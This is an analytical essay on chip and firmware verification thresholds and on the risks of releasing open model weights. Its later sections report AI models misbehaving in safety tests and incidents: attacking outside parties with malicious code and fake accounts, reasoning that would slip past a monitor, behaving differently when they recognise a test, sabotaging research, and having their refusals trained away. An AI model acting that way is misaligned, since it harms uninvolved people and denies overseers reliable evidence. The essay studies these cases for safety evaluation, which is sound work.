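*The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens EDA, 2026) found that only 5% of respondents working on chips reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version of a chip was good enough to go into production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. The 2026 survey had 320 respondents in this group, many working on processors and AI accelerators, and Siemens EDA recruited them the same way as in 2024. Most of the failures may not involve security, since respondents named ordinary logic errors, power and timing as causes of revisions, as well as firmware and security. The survey doesn't establish why the success rate fell.

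A revision, or respin, usually needs new masks. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts the cost of a full set at more than $1 million for the 28-nanometre manufacturing process, more than $10 million at 7 nanometres and up to about $40 million at 3 nanometres. A SemiWiki article promoting chips with reprogrammable sections as an alternative estimates that a full respin can delay a launch by six to twelve months. *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan* (Nenni, 2026) describes the pressure on engineers to avoid respins. That pressure could also make them reluctant to raise a late doubt.

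If most designs need a respin anyway, a boot-code flaw that engineers find while testing the first chips may add little to the cost, because they can fix it in the version they already planned. The same flaw found after the last planned respin could cost tens of millions of dollars to fix.

### What AI reviewers find in hardware and firmware

In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI for chip verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% called it broadly integrated. The most common uses were debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage.

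In *SecRTL-Bench*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models on security flaws in hardware code. They used AI agents to plant 413 flaws in 270 open-source designs, and 331 of the flaws changed only one line. They kept a flaw only if simulation showed that the altered design broke a security rule and the original did not. The table shows results for five of the models when they could consult a reference list of hardware weaknesses.

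| Model | Reported a flaw | Right type among five guesses | F1 for locating the lines | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.9% | 26.0% | 4.6% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.2% | 55.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73.9% | 66.5% | 51.2% | 70.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.3% | 50.9% | 36.1% | 60.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.5% | 46.8% | 23.0% | 43.0% |

The first column is probably recall. Peng, Guo and colleagues say it also covers the 270 clean designs, but the published percentages match whole numbers out of the 413 flawed designs alone. For example, Gemini's score without the reference list, 78.69%, equals 325 of 413. The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate.

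Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest detection rate, but in most of the flawed designs it didn't name the right type of flaw, even with five guesses. Such a report would count as a miss on EVMbench. Gemini reported fewer flaws but identified far more of them correctly, so it would probably be more useful to an engineer fixing the design. Gemini repaired 98% of the flaws when the researchers told it their type and location, so the main difficulty is finding them. Planted one-line changes may be easier to spot than natural flaws, especially if the original open-source design was in a model's training data.

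Earlier results point to similar limitations. *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026) found that a model could recognise known weaknesses but sometimes pursued a problem other than the one in the design. *VerilogLAVD* (2025) notes that language models often raise many false alarms on hardware code. It therefore has the model write detection rules, which ordinary software then applies.

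*LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests FirmHive, a system in which AI agents split the analysis of a device's files among themselves. On real firmware, FirmHive identified 1,802 vulnerabilities, about 1.5 times as many as existing security tools, with a precision of 71%. That is about twice the precision of the best contract auditor that Gao and colleagues tested, though the two studies counted false alarms differently. Precision doesn't measure how many flaws FirmHive missed.

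Checking a firmware finding can be slow because it may require the device itself. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes AI agents that searched small firmware images from real products. They identified the open-source software inside, looked for flaws in its source code and traced them back to the firmware. But they couldn't pinpoint flaws correctly unless people required them to validate their findings. For that validation, an agent asked its operators to buy devices and handle Bluetooth equipment. By contrast, an agent can attack a simulated copy of a smart contract for a few dollars.

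### Setting thresholds for a device

The cost of a missed flaw in a device is roughly the number of devices sold, times the share that attackers reach, times the loss per compromised device. Suppose a maker will sell 10 million devices, and each successful attack costs $500. If attackers need physical access to each device and reach one in 10,000, the missed flaw costs $500,000. If they can attack over the internet and reach one in ten, it costs $500 million.

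Suppose also that checking a suspected flaw costs $4,000, fixing a real one before manufacture costs almost nothing, and a respin costs $20 million. The threshold for each action is its cost divided by the cost of a miss.

| Decision | Attack needs physical access | Attack works remotely |
|---|---|---|
| Before manufacture, check if the chance of a flaw exceeds | 0.8% | 0.0008% |
| After manufacture, pay for a respin if the chance exceeds | Never worthwhile | 4% |

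In the physical-access case, the respin costs 40 times as much as the flaw, so the maker would not pay for it even if the flaw were certain. A review before manufacture is therefore worth far more than the same review a month later. If an update would prevent 90% of the loss, the thresholds for checking updatable firmware are 8% and 0.008%, ten times those for boot code.

The largest uncertainty may be whether a flaw needs physical access. Even if the reviewer is 99% sure that it does, the remaining 1% chance raises the expected cost of a miss from $500,000 to about $5.5 million and lowers the checking threshold to about 0.07%. A reviewer should therefore estimate the access an attacker needs separately from the chance that the flaw is real.

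Physical attacks spread losses over many owners and years, so the average loss is a more useful guide here than it is for a smart contract that one theft could empty. But spread-out losses are also easier to ignore. Owners bear most of the $500 in the example, so a maker that counted only its own costs would set much looser thresholds.

Chip designers also have less evidence about how many flaws a reviewer misses, because they have no public equivalent of audit contests. Even if a model caught all 413 flaws in SecRTL-Bench, that result would only support the claim that its miss rate is at most 0.7%, and only for planted flaws of that kind. No published test comes close to supporting a threshold of 0.0008%. Until one does, an AI reviewer can add findings to the sign-off record, but its failure to find a flaw does not justify a waiver.

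## Model weights that cannot be recalled

Nobody controls how many copies of a published AI model exist, whereas a chip maker that finds a flaw in its boot code can't fix the chips already sold but can decide how many more to produce. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in 2025, is a file of about 65 gigabytes, and the smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. People who have downloaded the weights can run and copy them without the developer's permission or servers, even after the developer delists the model.

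Users can also change the model, including its safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger gpt-oss model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

Testing only the released version of a model can badly mislead reviewers. On one set of questions about biological risks, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after further training it scored above the human expert baseline. For open weights, a missed flaw is a dangerous ability that the review fails to uncover and someone else later brings out. A false alarm leads the developer to withhold a model that would have done little harm.

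Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, so an attacker has less to unlock. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that reduction. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that filtering worked well in open-weight protein models but that its effects did not necessarily survive further training.

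### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI set its limit in advance in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, which defines a "High" level of capability for each type of risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the unmodified larger model was below High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The company then asked whether an attacker could train the model to reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

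Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker with technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it specialist data. It then compared this modified model with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its High capability threshold. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. In tests with the outside organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. According to the model card, at least one existing open model came close to the modified gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

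Training the model for cyberattacks on 264 practice challenges made little difference. Any improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too soon rather than from a lack of security knowledge.

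OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either area. OpenAI had postponed the release in July for more safety testing, and it published the weights on 5 August 2025.

The company also asked outsiders to check its method. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and the model card lists which ones OpenAI implemented and which it did not. OpenAI had limited METR to suggestions that the company could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This limit kept the advice practical but excluded any test that would take months, even though the weights would be permanently public. METR published its account in October, 11 weeks after the release.

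### What the test could have missed

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what the model could do. Their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and other researchers had obtained better results by letting a model divide a task among several agents. Many of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

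More attempts can also make up for limited skill. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional-level challenges with 367 attempts at each. An attacker could hardly fail hundreds of times on a live network without being noticed, but one who searches public code or attacks a private copy of a smart contract can fail as often as the budget allows. AISI has since found that raising the usual limits on computing during a test changes the measured ability.

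The worst case found in such a test also reflects only the methods available at the time. Someone can download gpt-oss in 2027 and apply training methods and tools that did not exist when OpenAI tested it. The developer of a closed model can respond to better methods by retesting the model and restricting it, but OpenAI can only retest gpt-oss, because it cannot restrict copies that people have already downloaded.

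Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open models. They gave gpt-oss extra training but tested the others as released, so they probably overstated its lead. This supports their conclusion that the release added little risk. But many releases that each add little risk can together add a lot. Suppose a score of 60 on some test marks real danger and the best open model scores 40. If each new model scores 3 points more than the last, the seventh passes 60, although no developer made a large jump. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

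Comparing a model only with what already exists can also distort the balance of costs and benefits if reviewers adjust the harm but not the benefit. Suppose a release would bring $200 million in benefits, and misuse would cost $20 billion if the model is dangerous. The release is worthwhile if the chance of danger is below 1%. Now suppose an existing open model already provides 90% of the same abilities. The added harm falls to $2 billion and the added benefit to about $20 million, so the threshold stays at 1%. Adjusting only the harm would raise it to 10%.

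### Open-weight releases in 2026

Open models have become much more capable. Amazon (2026) announced Ergo on 1 December and compared it with other open and closed models. The table shows scores on a public coding test, a public test of command-line work, and Amazon's own test of very long tasks.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Ultra Long Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 46.2 | 20.5 |
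| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 63.3 | 13.1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 30.1 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 69.2 | 13.1 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 65.2 | 60.1 |

The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 5.5 on the coding test but got less than a quarter of its score on very long tasks. A developer who wants to show that a new model adds little to what is already available could reach different answers by choosing different tests.

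These scores measure how well a model does useful work, not what an attacker could train it to do. Still, they suggest that OpenAI's reassuring cybersecurity results from 2025 can't be carried over to newer open models. Ergo outscored GPT-5.5 on all 12 tests in Amazon's comparison, and AISI reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulated cyberattacks. Ergo's better coding doesn't prove that it could do the same, but it is a good reason to test whether it can.

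AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 and found that it trailed leading closed American models in cyber capability, but that result doesn't cover the later K3.1 Pro. A limited search found no published safety tests of Mistral Large 4, though Mistral may have run some. In August, Mistral released Shieldstral, a separate open model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. A company can use such a classifier to screen its own chatbot's inputs and outputs, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it can leave the classifier out.

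AISI also found that two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber capability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

### AI as grader, attacker and auditor

Automated reviewers already do much of this testing. In the gpt-oss review, AI models graded written answers about biology. OpenAI's o3 inserted errors into laboratory procedures to create training material, and it listed websites with solutions to the hacking challenges so the researchers could block those sites.

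AI also tests how models behave when they have a chance to do harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI used Petri, an auditing tool, to run 100 simulated scenarios. An auditor model, Claude Opus 5, ran each scenario, and the tested model received realistic responses to its commands without accessing the real internet. Other automated checks then searched the transcripts for harmful actions and the reasoning behind them.

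An auditor can find problems only in the transcripts it reads. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. An AI agent helped choose the transcripts, and the search found three incidents. But the agent overlooked a group of transcripts from tests with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident.

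Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to read. The search found all four known incidents again, a recall of 100%, and no others as serious. With only four cases, though, the true miss rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. The four are also too similar to count as independent evidence, because they all came from tests built by the same company.

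A model's reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. In one of those incidents, Claude Mythos 5 gave reasons for treating real targets as part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that its monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the mistaken reasoning made the actions look acceptable. AISI discovered a similar incident of its own in July 2026 when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*.

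### Models that recognise a test

In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Instead, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

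Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation. They added evidence to the model's notes on its earlier work that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it continue working, it attacked in every run. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A reviewer that only questioned the model would have formed a much better impression of it than one that watched it work.

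The 100 new scenarios tested whether other models would do something similar. Each model had a hacking challenge to solve and opportunities to attack people who were not involved in it.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
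| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros may mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might attack if the task were easier or it had better tools. Anyone who downloads an open model can supply such tools. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model often reached its text limit before a run finished.

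Opus 5.5 usually said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which sounds more reassuring. But the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

A model that believes a test is simulated can also look worse than it is, since it may think that an attack will hurt nobody. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. AISI still recommends treating harmful behaviour in such cases as important evidence, because some models also say during real use that they are in a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described its real targets as simulated.

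A clean test result can be almost worthless if dangerous models recognise the test. Suppose 10% of models would behave dangerously, and a test catches 80% of these when they don't recognise it. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If dangerous models recognise the test three-quarters of the time and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 20% of them, and a clean result lowers the chance to only about 8%.

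Better test design can reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research, using scenarios that the models could not reliably tell apart from records of real use. They found no sabotage in three Claude models, but cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success. In later AISI tests, Claude Mythos Preview continued a sabotage attempt that was already under way 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

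OpenAI's worst-case training probably makes it harder for a model to hide an ability, because it rewards the model for using that ability. It doesn't show whether the model will use the ability without being asked. All eight models in AISI's comparison have closed weights, so their developers can restrict them if the tests turn out to be misleading. A developer that has openly released a model's weights can't restrict the copies other people have downloaded.

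### What developers lose by withholding weights

Open weights are risky because the developer no longer controls them, but much of the case for them rests on that same lack of control. Amazon says its customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. OpenAI argues that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost can rule out other options. A hospital that keeps a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to an AI company, and no company can later raise the price or withdraw the model.

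Withholding weights also makes some research harder, including research on safety. Several of the studies of stated confidence and abstention needed open models because the researchers retrained the models or read their token probabilities. Developers of closed models can grant similar access, but then they choose who studies their products. Open models also let smaller companies build on existing work without depending on a competitor.

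A developer can usually end these losses by publishing the weights later. As with a permanent contract, waiting is therefore worth more if it brings new information, and less if a similar model will soon be available anyway. If open models reach the same cyber capability in four to seven months, keeping one model closed only delays misuse by that long. The delay could still be valuable if defenders use closed models to find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers get equally capable open models.

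Staged release is a compromise that OpenAI used in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four progressively larger versions between February and November. Today a developer can first give selected testers access to a model, then offer it to the public through its own servers, and finally release the weights for download.

But the early stages don't test the main risk of the last stage. Customers using a model on the developer's servers can't freely retrain it or remove its safeguards, so months without serious misuse there are weak evidence of what modified copies will do. Outside experts could test part of this risk by attempting worst-case training on the developer's computers before the release. They would need more than the 14 business days that limited METR's recommendations.

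### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even a careful developer controls only its own release. Suppose ten companies have built similar models that would do more harm than good if anyone published them. Each company tests its own model honestly, but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

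Philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member's estimate is the most likely to be too optimistic. This can happen even if no one is reckless or selfish. To bring the group's risk down to 10%, each company would have to cut its own chance of a mistaken release to about 1%.

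The curse also makes comparison with existing open models a weaker test. Once the most optimistic company has published its weights, every other company can truthfully say that its model adds little risk. One mistaken release can make the next nine look acceptable, even though each may be slightly more capable or easier to misuse than the one before.

Companies could reduce the problem by sharing their test results and acting on the group's judgement. If a release needed the support of at least six of the ten companies, and their errors were still independent, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 0.015%. In practice, their errors would not be independent, because companies use many of the same tests and could all miss the same danger. Competitors in different countries would also need a reason to accept the group's judgement.

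Giving every company a veto would create the opposite problem. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model to be dangerous, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would block a useful release.
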